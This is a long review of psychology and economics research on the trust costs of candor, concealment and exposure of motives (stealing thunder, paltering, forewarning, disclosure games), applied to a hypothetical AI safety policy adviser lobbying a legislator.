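# Persuasion research on the trust cost of disclosed and exposed motives, applied to AI safety advocacy

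## The question and the three outcomes to compare

Some people who work on AI policy think that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Many of the laws they favor also have milder justifications, such as preventing fraud or cyberattacks, and an advocate who expects a skeptical hearing may give only those. This is strategic framing, which means choosing reasons for their effect on an audience and leaving out the one that moves the speaker most. Critics have accused AI safety advocates of it. Psychologists and communication researchers have tested for decades how audiences react when they learn a speaker's motives, though almost none of those experiments involved AI safety. Their results bear on whether an advocate loses more trust when somebody exposes the framing later than she would have lost by stating her motive at the start.

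Suppose a policy adviser wants a law requiring AI companies to report serious safety incidents to a government agency. She thinks extinction is the main risk from AI, and she wants regulators to see the warning signs early. In a meeting with a legislator, she talks only about cyberattacks. She tells him that AI models help criminals break into hospitals and power companies, and that the government should hear about it when they do. Everything she says is true, but he leaves thinking that cyberattacks are her reason for wanting the law.

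### Three outcomes

The adviser could have opened by telling the legislator that extinction worries her most. That would have been candor, which means stating one's main motive and actual beliefs before anyone else reveals them. If she keeps quiet and he never finds out, the result is undetected concealment. If a rival lobbyist sends him an essay in which she gives extinction as her reason for working on the bill, the result is exposure, in which a third party reveals a motive or fact that the speaker had left out or denied.

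She can choose whether to disclose her motive, but if she stays silent, other people determine whether it stays hidden or is exposed. She therefore has to compare all three outcomes. Exposure might lose her far more trust than candor would, but silence could still be her best choice if nobody ever looks. If the legislator's staff read her essays, though, silence could be a poor choice even if candor would lose her some support.

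Most experiments compare two of these outcomes at a time. Studies of stealing thunder, the tactic of revealing damaging information about oneself before an opponent or journalist does, compare people who confess first with people whom someone else exposes. Those who confess are generally seen as more credible, according to *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*. Researchers on forewarning tell one group before a message that it is meant to persuade them and tell another group nothing. For instance, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive chatbot about a policy and told a third of them its purpose beforehand. Researchers on trust repair study what happens after the damage is visible. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had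 participants lose money to an untrustworthy partner, who had lied to half of them about what he would do, and then tracked whether trust returned.

| Research tradition | What the researchers compare | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing thunder | Self-disclosure with exposure | Undetected concealment |
| Forewarning | Disclosure with silence | Exposure |
| Trust repair | Visible misconduct after a lie with the same misconduct and no lie | Candor |
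| Paltering in negotiation | Truth, deception before discovery, deception after discovery | Nothing |

The gaps matter because the two largest traditions, read alone, push the adviser in opposite directions. The stealing-thunder results favor speaking up, but they take it for granted that the secret comes out. Forewarning experiments put a price on speaking up and leave out what happens to those who stay silent and get caught. (Some stealing-thunder experiments do include a control group that hears nothing damaging. From the listener's side that is close to undetected concealment.)

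*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports a rare bargaining experiment with all three outcomes. Eighty students each played the owner of a plot of land worth $36–44 million to someone building houses and more than $60 million to a commercial developer. Each student negotiated face to face with a buyer, trained by the researchers, whose real plan was commercial development. When the student asked about this, some buyers admitted it, some lied and said they would build houses, and the rest paltered, meaning that they used true statements to create a false impression: "We have only ever developed residential property before." The students then wrote down the lowest price they would accept and rated their trust in the buyer from 1 to 7. Finally, they opened an envelope that revealed the buyer's real plan and rated their trust again.

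Before the envelope, deceptive buyers had the advantage on price. Students who heard the truth held out for $53.6 million on average, about $7 million more than those who heard the palter ($46.5 million) and $8 million more than those who heard the lie ($45.2 million). Trust on a seven-point scale was 4.67 for honest buyers, 5.05 for palterers and 4.82 for liars, with no statistically significant differences. After the envelope exposed the deception, trust fell by 1.85 points for palterers and 2.24 for liars. Trust in the honest buyers moved by about half a point, which the researchers treat as no change.

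The size of that drop should not carry over to the adviser. The buyers, when asked directly, hid a fact that cost the students money. A legislator who votes for a sound reporting law may have lost nothing by not knowing why his visitor wanted it. The data's origin is also in question because one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other papers. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* collected responses from her four co-authors. Three said that Gino had gathered no data for the main experiments, only for a pilot survey of executives, and the fourth did not know.

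### Emphasis, omission and false statements

"Leaving out the main reason" can refer to emphasis, omission or a false statement. With emphasis, the adviser mentions extinction in a sentence and spends the rest of the half hour on cyberattacks. This is compatible with candor, because the legislator knows what moves her and can ask about it. With omission, she doesn't mention extinction at all. She makes a false statement if the legislator asks whether this is really about the extinction scenarios he has read about and she says no.

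Paltering falls between omission and a false statement. Asked the same question, the adviser might reply that she has spent the past three years on hospital break-ins. If that is true, she has not lied, but she has still led him to a false conclusion. Rogers and colleagues define lying by omission more narrowly than people usually do, as when a negotiator knows that her counterpart holds a mistaken belief and does not correct it. By that standard, the adviser's silence is not a lie by omission until the legislator remarks, "So this is about hackers," and she nods along.

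Once audiences know that someone has misled them, they apparently don't care much about these differences. Wiegmann, in *Is lying morally different from misleading?*, gave 761 participants ten matched pairs of cases. In one, Dennis wants to keep an annoying friend away from a party he is going to. He can tell her that he isn't going, which is a lie, or that he has to work, which is true. Participants judged the two answers about equally wrong and expected about the same consequences for future trust. Yet a clear majority said they would rather mislead than lie if they had to deceive someone. Rogers and colleagues likewise found that people who paltered thought their conduct considerably more ethical than their counterparts did. An adviser who thinks her conduct is acceptable because every word was true may well be underestimating how badly the legislator will take it.

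"About equally" may be too strong. In the land negotiation, the students rated exposed palterers 2.98 for honesty and exposed liars 2.32. In an online version, 155 people imagined a similar sale and rated their trust in the palterer at 2.54, the liar at 2.18 and an honest buyer at 3.54. Neither gap between palterers and liars was statistically significant, but both favored the palterer, and samples this small could easily miss a modest difference.

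Philosophers disagree about whether lying deserves more censure than misleading. Webber (2023) holds that it generally does, because people need to rely on one another for information. A listener who catches someone misleading him can still take that person's literal words at face value, but he can't if he catches that person lying. Clea Rees, whom Webber discusses, reaches the opposite conclusion. A hearer has to trust both what a speaker asserts and what she implies, and Rees argues that a liar exploits only the first kind of trust while a misleader exploits both.

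People may judge plain omission less harshly than either, because the listener could have asked and so shares some of the responsibility. This changes when the listener asks a direct question. In a further experiment, Rogers and colleagues found that people judged a palter less ethical when it answered a question than when the speaker volunteered it. The adviser therefore takes a greater risk when the legislator asks her why she cares than when she gives her prepared pitch.

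The purpose of a deception also affects trust. In *Prosocial Lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) ran four experiments in which lies meant to help the listener raised trust in the liar. They suspect that much earlier research on the harm of deception measured how people react to selfishness. The adviser thinks she is protecting everyone, including the legislator, and he might be similarly lenient if he saw it that way. But he may think instead that she was managing him.

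### When strategic framing is honest

Leaving out one's strongest motive isn't necessarily deceptive. The adviser may fully believe the cyberattack argument and think it justifies the law by itself. She is then offering a sound reason that she accepts, and having another reason doesn't make the law any worse. Political philosophers distinguish the reasons that justify a policy from the reasons that motivate its supporters. A citizen whose religion moves her to favor some restriction can still offer secular arguments for it, and other people can weigh those arguments without asking about her motives. People also don't list every reason in a half-hour meeting. If the legislator sits on a committee for infrastructure security, cyberattacks are the risk he can act on.

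Neblo (2014), in *Motive Matters*, takes the other side. He argues against the philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens arguing for coercive laws should stick to "public reasons", ones that people of any faith or worldview could recognize as having some force. Neblo objects that almost any position on the national agenda has a respectable argument available, so if sincerity does not matter, everyone can pick one that fits what they already wanted, and the rule restrains nobody. He sets out two standards of sincerity. Under the weak one, a speaker must honestly think that a reasonable person could give her public argument significant weight, even if it does not decide the matter for her. Under the strong one, she must believe she is offering the best public reasons available and follow them even where they lead away from the policy she prefers.

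The strong standard suggests asking whether the adviser would still want this law if she became convinced that AI could not cause extinction. If she would, the essay that the lobbyist digs up shows only that she had a second reason. If she would not, it shows that the cyberattack case was a pretext.

The answer can depend on the bill's details. Suppose the legislator offers to limit the reporting duty to incidents in which outsiders misuse a model. Someone worried only about cyberattacks might accept, but the adviser would not, because she also wants companies to report models that escape their developers' control during internal tests. She then has to refuse a reasonable compromise without giving her reason, or make up a different one. Her framing stops being honest once her two motives would lead her to support different bills.

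Rawls's rule gives her little justification anyway. He wanted to keep laws from being based on religious and similar doctrines. The claim that AI might cause extinction is a prediction, and a legislator of any faith can examine the evidence for it.

### Persuasion and trust

Being persuaded means moving toward the speaker's position, whereas trusting someone means being willing to be vulnerable to them because one expects them to behave well. The legislator can back the bill and never take the adviser's calls again, or reject it and keep asking for her opinion. Experimenters often measure only one of these outcomes, and it is a mistake to treat a result about one as a result about the other.

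The clearest case of acceptance and trust moving in opposite directions comes from the pandemic. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) report experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without raising acceptance.

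Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that their chatbot moved people 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a disclosure and 6.3 points when they had read about its aim and instructions. Those who read the disclosure also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. But the disclosure revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, so participants learned of the motive and the plan to conceal it at the same time. The study therefore mixes forewarning with exposure and is a poor guide to how people would treat an adviser who volunteers her own motive.

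It also matters whether researchers measured trust in the communicator alone or in the communicator's wider field. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* reports experiments in which balanced messages did not make communicators seem less trustworthy, but the experiments did not measure trust in the wider medical or scientific community. Similarly, exposing an adviser's motives may make the legislator warier of the next person who comes to him about AI safety, and a rating of the adviser alone would miss that.

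Researchers commonly report the size of such effects as Cohen's d or r. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. In the chatbot experiment, disclosure lowered the average score by 6.8 points after statistical adjustment. The standard deviation was about 27, so d was 0.25 (an r of about .12). If one picked a person at random from each group, the one who saw no disclosure would have the higher score about 57 times in 100.

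*Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* treats an r of .10 as small, .20 as medium and .30 as large (d values of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6), and an r of .40 or more as probably a gross overestimate. In the face-to-face land negotiation, the gap in rated honesty between truthful and paltering buyers had a d of 1.57, or an r of about .6. In the larger online version, the gap in trust between the same two kinds of buyer works out to a d of about 0.6, which is still large but much more plausible.

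## Theories of why a hidden motive costs trust

When the legislator learns that extinction is the adviser's main worry, he might trust her less because of the motive or because she hid it. If the motive bothers him, she loses about as much trust by telling him herself as she would if somebody else did, but she can avoid most of the loss by telling him if he only minds the hiding. Psychologists and economists have several theories, which differ on whether the motive or the hiding lowers trust.

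### Attribution

Attribution theorists study how people explain one another's behavior. According to the psychologist Harold Kelley, a listener can attribute a claim to the speaker's own characteristics, to pressure from the situation, or to the facts. If the speaker's background would have led her to make the claim anyway, the listener gives the facts less credit, which Kelley called discounting. If her background should have led her to say the opposite, the listener concludes that the facts must be strong, which Kelley called augmentation.

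Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) tested these ideas with a story about a small town whose main industry had to change how it disposed of waste. A rapid overhaul could put the company in financial trouble, while gradual changes could permanently ruin a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech supporting the environmental side. Wood (1978) reports in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* that some participants learned that the lawyer had earlier ties to industry or to environmental groups, and some learned whether he was speaking to company workers or to a group of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

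When the lawyer had environmental ties, participants thought he was sincere but had a knowledge bias, meaning that his background had skewed his view of the facts. He was less persuasive than a lawyer with industry ties who took the same position. When he spoke to environmentalists, participants suspected a reporting bias, meaning he was shading his words to suit the audience. They rated him insincere, and the speech did little to persuade them.

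The adviser could run into either problem. If she is candid, the legislator may suspect a knowledge bias, reasoning that someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will see danger in any incident report. That would make her less persuasive without making her seem dishonest. She might even seem more sincere, because she would have nothing to gain by bringing up extinction with a skeptical audience. If she hides the motive and he never learns of it, he will see no bias to discount, unless he notices how closely her argument fits his committee's work on infrastructure security. If he does learn of it, he can suspect both biases, because she has strong views about AI and she also adjusted what she said to suit him.

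That last step is an extrapolation. Participants knew about the lawyer's background or his audience before the speech, so nobody caught him hiding anything.

The cost of a known bias may also be smaller than the mayoral study suggests. The researchers compared a speaker who confirmed people's suspicions with one who defied them, so the gap includes a bonus for defying them. A speaker whose hidden motive goes undetected is more like one listeners know nothing about. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano that included such an unknown speaker. The speaker who confirmed expectations was slightly less credible than the unknown one but just as persuasive.

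Wood also suspected that there are limits to the extra trust speakers gain by speaking against type. When a claim is far from what listeners already believe, they may refuse to accept that the facts led the speaker to it, whatever the speaker's background, and look for a bias instead. A legislator who considers extinction science fiction might react this way even to an adviser with no obvious reason to exaggerate. But Wood expected listeners to rely on clues about the speaker mainly when an issue has no consequences for them. A legislator who has to vote on the bill may pay more attention to the arguments.

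Some of the discount may wear off with time. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discuss an early explanation for the "sleeper effect", in which a message changes more opinions after a delay than it did at first. The explanation is that listeners who suspect the speaker's motives resist the message at first, but later remember it and forget who said it. This would help the adviser's bill more than her reputation, because it depends on the legislator forgetting that the argument came from her.

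### Persuasion knowledge

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, set out to describe what people know about persuasion and how they use it. Over the years, people form beliefs about what salespeople and advertisers want, which tactics they use and how those tactics work. They draw on these beliefs once they think that somebody is trying to influence them. Friestad and Wright's "change of meaning" principle concerns the point at which someone first sees an action as a tactic. A shopper may enjoy a clerk's compliment until he realizes that she pays it to everyone who tries on a jacket. From then on he hears a sales technique and guards against it. (Researchers on stealing thunder use the same phrase for a different idea, that listeners reinterpret a damaging fact when the speaker volunteers it.)

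Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, studied a tactic that few people recognize, which is to make people more likely to do something they approve of by asking whether they intend to do it. The researchers asked marketing students how likely they were to floss their teeth in the next week, or to eat fatty foods. Some saw only the question, and others also saw a small tag beneath it that named a sponsor. A week later the students reported what they had done.

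| Question the students saw | Times flossed | Times ate fatty food |
|---|---|---|
| None on this behavior | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Question with no sponsor | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| Question from a national dental or medical association | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Question from a trade group with an obvious profit motive | 1.8 | 3.7 |

The trade groups were fictitious and represented dental product makers and fruit growers. In a separate test, students saw far more persuasive intent in the trade groups' questions than in identical questions without a sponsor (5.9 versus 2.4 on a seven-point scale).

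An obvious motive roughly canceled the effect of the question about fatty food. It reversed the effect of the question about flossing, so the dental manufacturers would have done better to ask nothing. The difference matters for the adviser, because exposure might only erase what she gained from strategic framing, or it might leave her worse off than if she had never visited. The flossing result is hard to take at face value, though, because it works out to an r of about .41, large enough to suggest an overestimate, and relies on the students' own reports. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems apply the model to companies that exaggerate their virtues, as in greenwashing, and do expect a reversal. They argue that a company's messages start to hurt it once customers become suspicious.

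Persuasion knowledge doesn't always count against the speaker. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that this knowledge led people to judge marketers less favorably in most studies, but that the findings vary considerably. In some experiments, people found a speaker more credible after thinking about persuasion if they considered her tactic credible.

The legislator already knows that the adviser wants his vote. If she discloses her motive, he learns only why she wants it, so his trust in her should fall less than trust in the dental manufacturers fell because of the sponsor's tag. If she conceals the motive and he never learns of it, he will probably take the hospital break-ins as a fair picture of the problem. If he did find out, he would reconsider the conversation. The hospital stories were true, but he would see that she picked them to influence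 him, and he might wonder what else she picked for that reason.

### Reactance

Brehm (1966), in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance*, argued that people who feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose become motivated to get it back. They may do the opposite of what the speaker wants, or turn against the speaker. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, list threats to freedom as one of three motives for resisting persuasion, along with reluctance to change and concern about deception.

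A speaker can provoke reactance without raising concern about deception, since she can be both honest and overbearing. An adviser who says that everyone will die unless the legislator votes yes may be candid, but she leaves him little room to refuse. She would apply much less pressure by saying that extinction is her main concern and that he may see it differently. According to reactance theory, candor reduces trust only when it comes with pressure, although it may be hard to mention extinction without applying any.

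Concealment that goes undetected should provoke no reactance, as long as the cyberattack pitch isn't pushy. After exposure, the legislator may feel that the advocate steered a decision he thought was his own. He can reassert himself by voting no if the vote is still ahead, or by no longer taking her calls if it is over. But reactance theory deals more with resistance than with trust. Many patients, for example, resent a doctor's orders without doubting the doctor's honesty.

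### What silence tells a careful listener

Some economic models imply that a speaker gains nothing by hiding a motive, because a careful listener assumes the worst about anyone who keeps quiet. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) developed this argument for sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it or say nothing, but can't lie.

Suppose that three kinds of adviser visit the legislator in equal numbers. If he knew their motives, he would rate his trust in them from 0 to 100 as follows:

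- The cyber specialist cares only about cyberattacks. He would give her 90.
- The extinction-minded adviser worries mainly about extinction, but would support the law for the sake of cyberattacks alone. He would give her 40.
- The adviser with a pretext doesn't care about cyberattacks and wants the law for other reasons. He would give her 20.

If all three advisers keep quiet about their motives, the legislator can't tell them apart and gives each the average rating, 50. The cyber specialist can raise her rating to 90 by proving her motive. Once she does, a silent adviser must be one of the other two, so the legislator lowers his rating of silent advisers to 30. The extinction-minded adviser now prefers to disclose and get 40. Only the adviser with a pretext is left, so the legislator gives anyone who stays silent a 20. Economists call this process unraveling.

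The argument depends on strong assumptions. The legislator has to know that each visitor has a motive to reveal, and the visitor has to be able to prove it without any burden. The visitor must also be unable to lie, which is doubtful for motives, since the adviser with a pretext can say she cares only about cyberattacks. Published essays and a work history offer some proof, but not the kind a seller can offer by letting a buyer inspect the goods.

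People may not reason this way even when the assumptions hold. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information and receivers had to act on what they saw. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence without repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted the receivers' actions accurately, and how much they withheld depended on those predictions.

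The extinction-minded adviser loses 10 points by being candid if the legislator, like the less suspicious receivers, rates silent advisers at 50, but she gains 10 if he rates them at 30. A legislator who meets lobbyists every week and often learns later what they were after may get the feedback those receivers lacked, but someone who reads one op-ed by the adviser probably won't.

Exposure does surprisingly little harm in this model. An unsuspecting legislator who learns of the extinction-minded adviser's motive lowers his rating from 50 to 40, the same rating he would have given if she had disclosed it. A fully suspicious legislator had assumed she was using a pretext, so he raises his rating from 20 to 40. Neither penalizes her for having concealed her motive.

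Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows why candor can damage an adviser's reputation even when her goals match the decision maker's. In his model, the true state of the world is either 0 or 1, and an adviser with imperfect evidence reports on it to a decision maker. A good adviser shares the decision maker's goals, while a bad one always wants him to take as high an action as possible, so she has a reason to report 1. The decision maker therefore grows warier of anyone who reports 1, including a good adviser who is telling the truth. This gives a good adviser who wants him to listen next time a reason to report 0. When she cares enough about her reputation, her reports convey no information.

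An extinction warning could work like a report of 1. Some advocates might read extinction risk into any incident, so a more careful adviser who sees real warning signs may keep quiet to avoid sounding like them. A legislator who knows this can't take her silence as a sign of safety. Under other conditions, an unbiased expert instead takes the unpopular position to prove her independence, so the legislator can't treat blunt advice as proof of honesty either.

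Chung and Harbaugh tested games of this kind in the laboratory and found that most participants had a limited reluctance to lie. They conclude that making an expert's incentives transparent can improve communication but doesn't guarantee unbiased advice.

### Building credibility and spending it

The legislator may deal with the adviser for years. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives he doesn't know. She can show that she is reliable only through her actions, so she earns trust by repeatedly giving him accurate and valuable information. But an adviser who is working against him can earn trust the same way. She behaves well while his future trust is worth more to her than deceiving him now, and deceives him once the gain is large enough.

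Trust can take much longer to gain than to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the legislator initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be on his side or against him. If she is on his side, all her reports are accurate. If she is against him, 80 percent are accurate, because she wants to keep his trust. After five accurate reports he is 75 percent sure that she is on his side, and after ten he is 90 percent sure. A single false report reduces his confidence to zero, because an adviser on his side would never have made it.

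In a model like this, the adviser gains little by announcing her motives, because someone working against the legislator could make the same announcement. If she hides a motive and he doesn't find out, her true stories about hospital break-ins keep adding to her credibility. If he does find out, the effect depends on what he thinks a trustworthy adviser would have done. If he thinks trustworthy advisers leave out a motive like hers half as often as untrustworthy ones do, his confidence in her falls from 90 percent to about 82. If he thinks trustworthy advisers never leave it out, his confidence falls to zero. She therefore has a strong reason not to deny the motive when he asks about it, because many honest people would leave it out of a half-hour meeting, but far fewer would lie about it.

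### Where the theories disagree

| Account | Does candor cost trust? | Does exposure cost more than candor? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | It can make her seem biased, but also more sincere | Yes, she seems both biased and insincere |
| Persuasion knowledge | A little, if he already knows that she is lobbying him | Yes, he reinterprets what she told him |
| Reactance | Only if it comes with pressure | Yes, if he feels that she steered him |
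| Disclosure games | Not if he is suspicious of silence | No |
| Sobel's model | No, but it gains her little | It depends on whether trustworthy people hide such motives |

Much of the disagreement about candor comes from different assumptions about what listeners think of a speaker who doesn't state her motive. In the psychological experiments, listeners mostly have no suspicions until the researchers supply some, so learning of a motive can only lower their trust or, when the speaker argues against that motive, raise it. Grossman and Milgrom assume a listener who is suspicious from the start. The receivers studied by Jin and colleagues were often closer to unsuspecting, which suggests that an adviser who discloses her motive will usually lose some trust with people who know little about her. She may lose none with a legislator who has read about AI safety groups and already wonders whether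 concern about extinction is behind her visit.

The disagreement about exposure is harder to settle. In a disclosure game, the legislator learns only the information the adviser withheld. The psychological theories suggest that he also learns she was willing to manage him, and that he holds this against her separately. Grossman's and Milgrom's models exclude that second inference because nobody in them can lie, so silence can reveal unfavorable information but nothing about the adviser's character. Sobel's approach allows the inference, and its strength depends on how many honest people would also have kept quiet.

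One way to test whether the motive or its concealment reduces trust would be to keep the motive and the person who exposes it the same. Suppose the rival lobbyist sends the legislator essays by two advisers who both worry mainly about extinction. One had talked to the legislator for half an hour about cyberattacks without mentioning extinction, and the other had never met him. If he loses the same amount of trust in both, the motive is the cause. If he loses trust only in the one who visited, the cause is the concealment, or perhaps the mismatch between the reason she gave him and the one in her essay.

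## Experiments on revealing damaging facts first

Most published experiments on stealing thunder find that confessing first helps the person who does it. But the evidence comes mainly from students judging invented defendants, politicians and companies, and several researchers who tested the tactic found no clear benefit.

### The mock trials

Trial lawyers used this tactic long before psychologists tested it. If a defense attorney expects the prosecutor to bring up the worst evidence against her client, she mentions it first. The psychologist Kipling Williams remarked in Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005) that this goes against the idea that first impressions are important.

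Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, ran two mock trials. In the first, 257 college students read or heard a trial for assault. (A US Justice Department abstract misprints the number as 1,257.) The defendant had two earlier convictions for the same crime, according to Struthers and McMinn (2012), in *The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation*. Each student got one of three versions:

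- In the "no thunder" version, nobody mentioned the damaging evidence.
- In the "thunder" version, the prosecutor brought it up.
- In the "stolen thunder" version, the defense attorney brought it up and the prosecutor repeated it.

In the second trial, 148 students heard a civil negligence suit. The damaging evidence concerned the plaintiff's key witness, and either the witness revealed it, the opposing lawyer revealed it, or nobody did.

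In both trials the evidence did significantly less harm when it came from the side it hurt. Students were less inclined to find the assault defendant guilty if his own lawyer had told them about his record. Williams and his colleagues then used path analysis, a statistical method for testing whether one thing affects another through a third. The results suggested that stealing thunder changed verdicts by making the side that used it more credible.

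The three versions roughly match undetected concealment, exposure and candor. The repetition also has a parallel, since the rival lobbyist may send the legislator the adviser's essay after the adviser has told him what is in it. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that the tactic worked whether or not the opposing lawyer also brought up the evidence.

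### Credibility or a change of meaning

Dolnik and her colleagues proposed a different explanation for the benefit. Their mock jurors interpreted the evidence as less damaging when it came from the person it incriminated. In one version, a man who had been drinking before he drove added that he hadn't drunk enough to be intoxicated, but admitting the drinking without playing it down also worked.

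Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the Blow*, suggest why a damaging fact looks worse when somebody else reveals it. People may infer that the speaker was hiding the fact, and that she would take that risk only if it were serious. Other researchers attribute the effect to scarcity, arguing that information seems more important when it looks like a secret.

If the credibility explanation is right, the legislator will trust the adviser more for having told him about her worry about extinction. If the change-of-meaning explanation is right, he will find the worry less alarming or less strange because she mentioned it as though it were ordinary, but his opinion of her may not change.

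The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. When Dolnik and her colleagues statistically controlled for how credible jurors found the speaker, the benefit did not shrink significantly. Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, argues that neither team showed that its measure of credibility was reliable. The 1993 measure combined ratings of how trustworthy, prepared and convincing the speaker was. Because a rating of how convincing someone is will almost inevitably predict the verdict, the 1993 path analysis may have overstated the role of trust. Fennis and Stroebe later found that perceived trustworthiness explained part of the benefit for companies, but they had only 74 participants. Both processes could easily operate at once.

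### When listeners recognize the tactic

The benefit seems to depend on listeners taking the disclosure at face value. In one of Dolnik's conditions, the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used the stealing-thunder tactic on them, and the tactic no longer worked. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, similarly found that announcing its own crisis before the media did helped an organization only when participants weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them.

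Both results fit the idea of persuasion knowledge, and they are a problem for the adviser. A legislator knows from the start that the adviser wants to persuade him, so he may be closer to Lee's aware participants than to the unaware ones. A rival could also tell him that AI safety groups coach their people to bring up extinction early because it makes them sound honest. Still, a speaker who loses the benefit of confessing does about as badly as one exposed by somebody else, not worse.

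The likelihood of discovery may also matter. Krylova, Longacre and Phillips (2018) found that people who confessed seemed more credible when nobody else was likely to find out. On that evidence, an adviser who has published essays about extinction would gain less credibility by mentioning it than one who has never written about it. Kotowski tested a similar idea by telling some readers that another person could have revealed the information. This made no significant difference to how credible they found the speaker.

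How hard listeners think may also matter, but the findings conflict. Howard, Brewer and Williams (2006), in *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, made it easy for some mock jurors to think through the evidence and hard for others. Stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts only among those who couldn't think the evidence through, apparently because they used the speaker's credibility as a shortcut. An unpublished study by Ondrus and Williams (1995), which Kotowski describes, found that stealing thunder helped more when people were not mentally busy.

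If Howard and his colleagues are right, candor will do little to win the vote of a legislator who studies the bill closely. It could still affect whether he trusts the adviser, just as a juror can think a defense lawyer is honest and still convict her client.

### Companies and public agencies

Researchers in crisis communication used the design outside the courtroom. According to Struthers and McMinn, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) gave participants news that a Pepsi product was making people sick. Participants found the company more credible and likeable when it broke the news itself.

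Fennis and Stroebe measured what people did as well as what they said. They had 65 Dutch students read a news story about AescuMed, an invented drug company whose cholesterol pill could cause headaches. The students could then order a free health-check CD-ROM from the company. Of those who read that the company had announced the side effect, 59 percent (20 of 34) ordered the disc, compared with 13 percent (4 of 31) of those who read that an outside agency had discovered it. The effect, an r of about .48, is large enough that it may be an overestimate.

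Two more experiments varied the company's reputation. In one, a chemical company had spilled waste into the Rhine. In the other, an insurer had rejected almost all of its customers' claims, including valid ones. Students rated the company's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

| Who revealed the problem | Poor reputation | Good reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical company itself | 2.83 | 2.77 |
| Environmental group | 2.31 | 2.78 |
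| Insurer itself | 2.60 | 3.01 |
| News outlet | 2.30 | 3.16 |

Only the companies with poor reputations gained from revealing the problem. Fennis and Stroebe argue that people expect such companies to hide bad news, so honesty surprises them. The other companies' good reputations seem to have protected them already, so a confession had less damage to prevent. Each group in these comparisons had fewer than 20 students, and the insurer's gain was barely significant.

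If the pattern holds, candor helps most with an audience that expects the speaker to hide something. An adviser who volunteers her real agenda would impress a legislator who thinks AI safety groups hide theirs more than a legislator who already trusts her. The AescuMed experiment suggests that an unknown speaker can also benefit, since the students knew nothing about the company's past.

*Should the shady steal thunder?* (Beldad, van Laar and Hegner, 2018) is consistent with this, although it seems at first to contradict it. In the study, 273 Dutch participants were given a crisis scenario, and a company with a good reputation ended up with more trust after stealing thunder than a company with a bad one. Because both companies confessed, the comparison shows the benefit of a good reputation, but it doesn't show that a company with a good reputation gains more by confessing than by letting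 someone else break the news.

They also found that whether confession beat exposure depended on the type of crisis. Confession did better when a product had harmed people than when the company had behaved immorally. An audience that regards an adviser's hidden motive as a moral failing may therefore give the adviser less credit for confessing it.

Evidence from real events is scarce. *Breaking bad news without breaking trust* (2018) describes an independent Dutch regulator that was about to announce its own error. The researchers surveyed public trust five days before the announcement and, two days after it, ran an experiment on the effects of the regulator's press release and of newspaper articles about the error. The press release did not lower trust. The articles made the regulator seem less competent, but no less honest or well-meaning. The press release also included an apology and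 described improvements, while the articles focused on what went wrong, so the difference may have little to do with who spoke first.

Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western countries. They concluded that revealing damaging facts first may be less powerful in some cultures than in others.

Exposure may also reach more people than confession does. Struthers and McMinn describe several studies by Ondrus (1998) of politicians caught up in scandals. Journalists found a story about a politician's unpaid child support less interesting if he had revealed it himself, and newspapers published far more articles about transgressions that a reporter had uncovered. However, when Ondrus asked people to write the child-support story themselves, they wrote more if the politician had confessed. A lobbyist who exposes the adviser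 will presumably tell more than one legislator, and an experiment that measures one reader's trust leaves out the damage from this wider reach.

### Explaining why one is confessing

There doesn't seem to be a meta-analysis of stealing thunder. The closest thing to an overall estimate is in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (2025), where Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues pooled six of their own experiments, with 1,573 students in total, including those that hadn't worked well alone.

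The main experiment concerned Brian Wallace, an invented politician who campaigned against corruption. His team had accepted money from a donor on a prohibited list and then returned it. Some of the 201 students learned this from an oversight committee and others from Wallace. In some versions he also said he was coming forward because he didn't want to break the public's trust and because dishonesty is unjust. In others he described how his team had investigated and found the donation. The students rated him from 1 to 9.

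| How students learned of the donation | Trustworthiness | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight committee | 3.76 | 4.34 |
| Wallace, without explanation | 4.75 | 4.90 |
| Wallace, saying why he was confessing | 5.63 | 5.75 |
| Wallace, saying how he found the problem | 5.73 | 5.66 |
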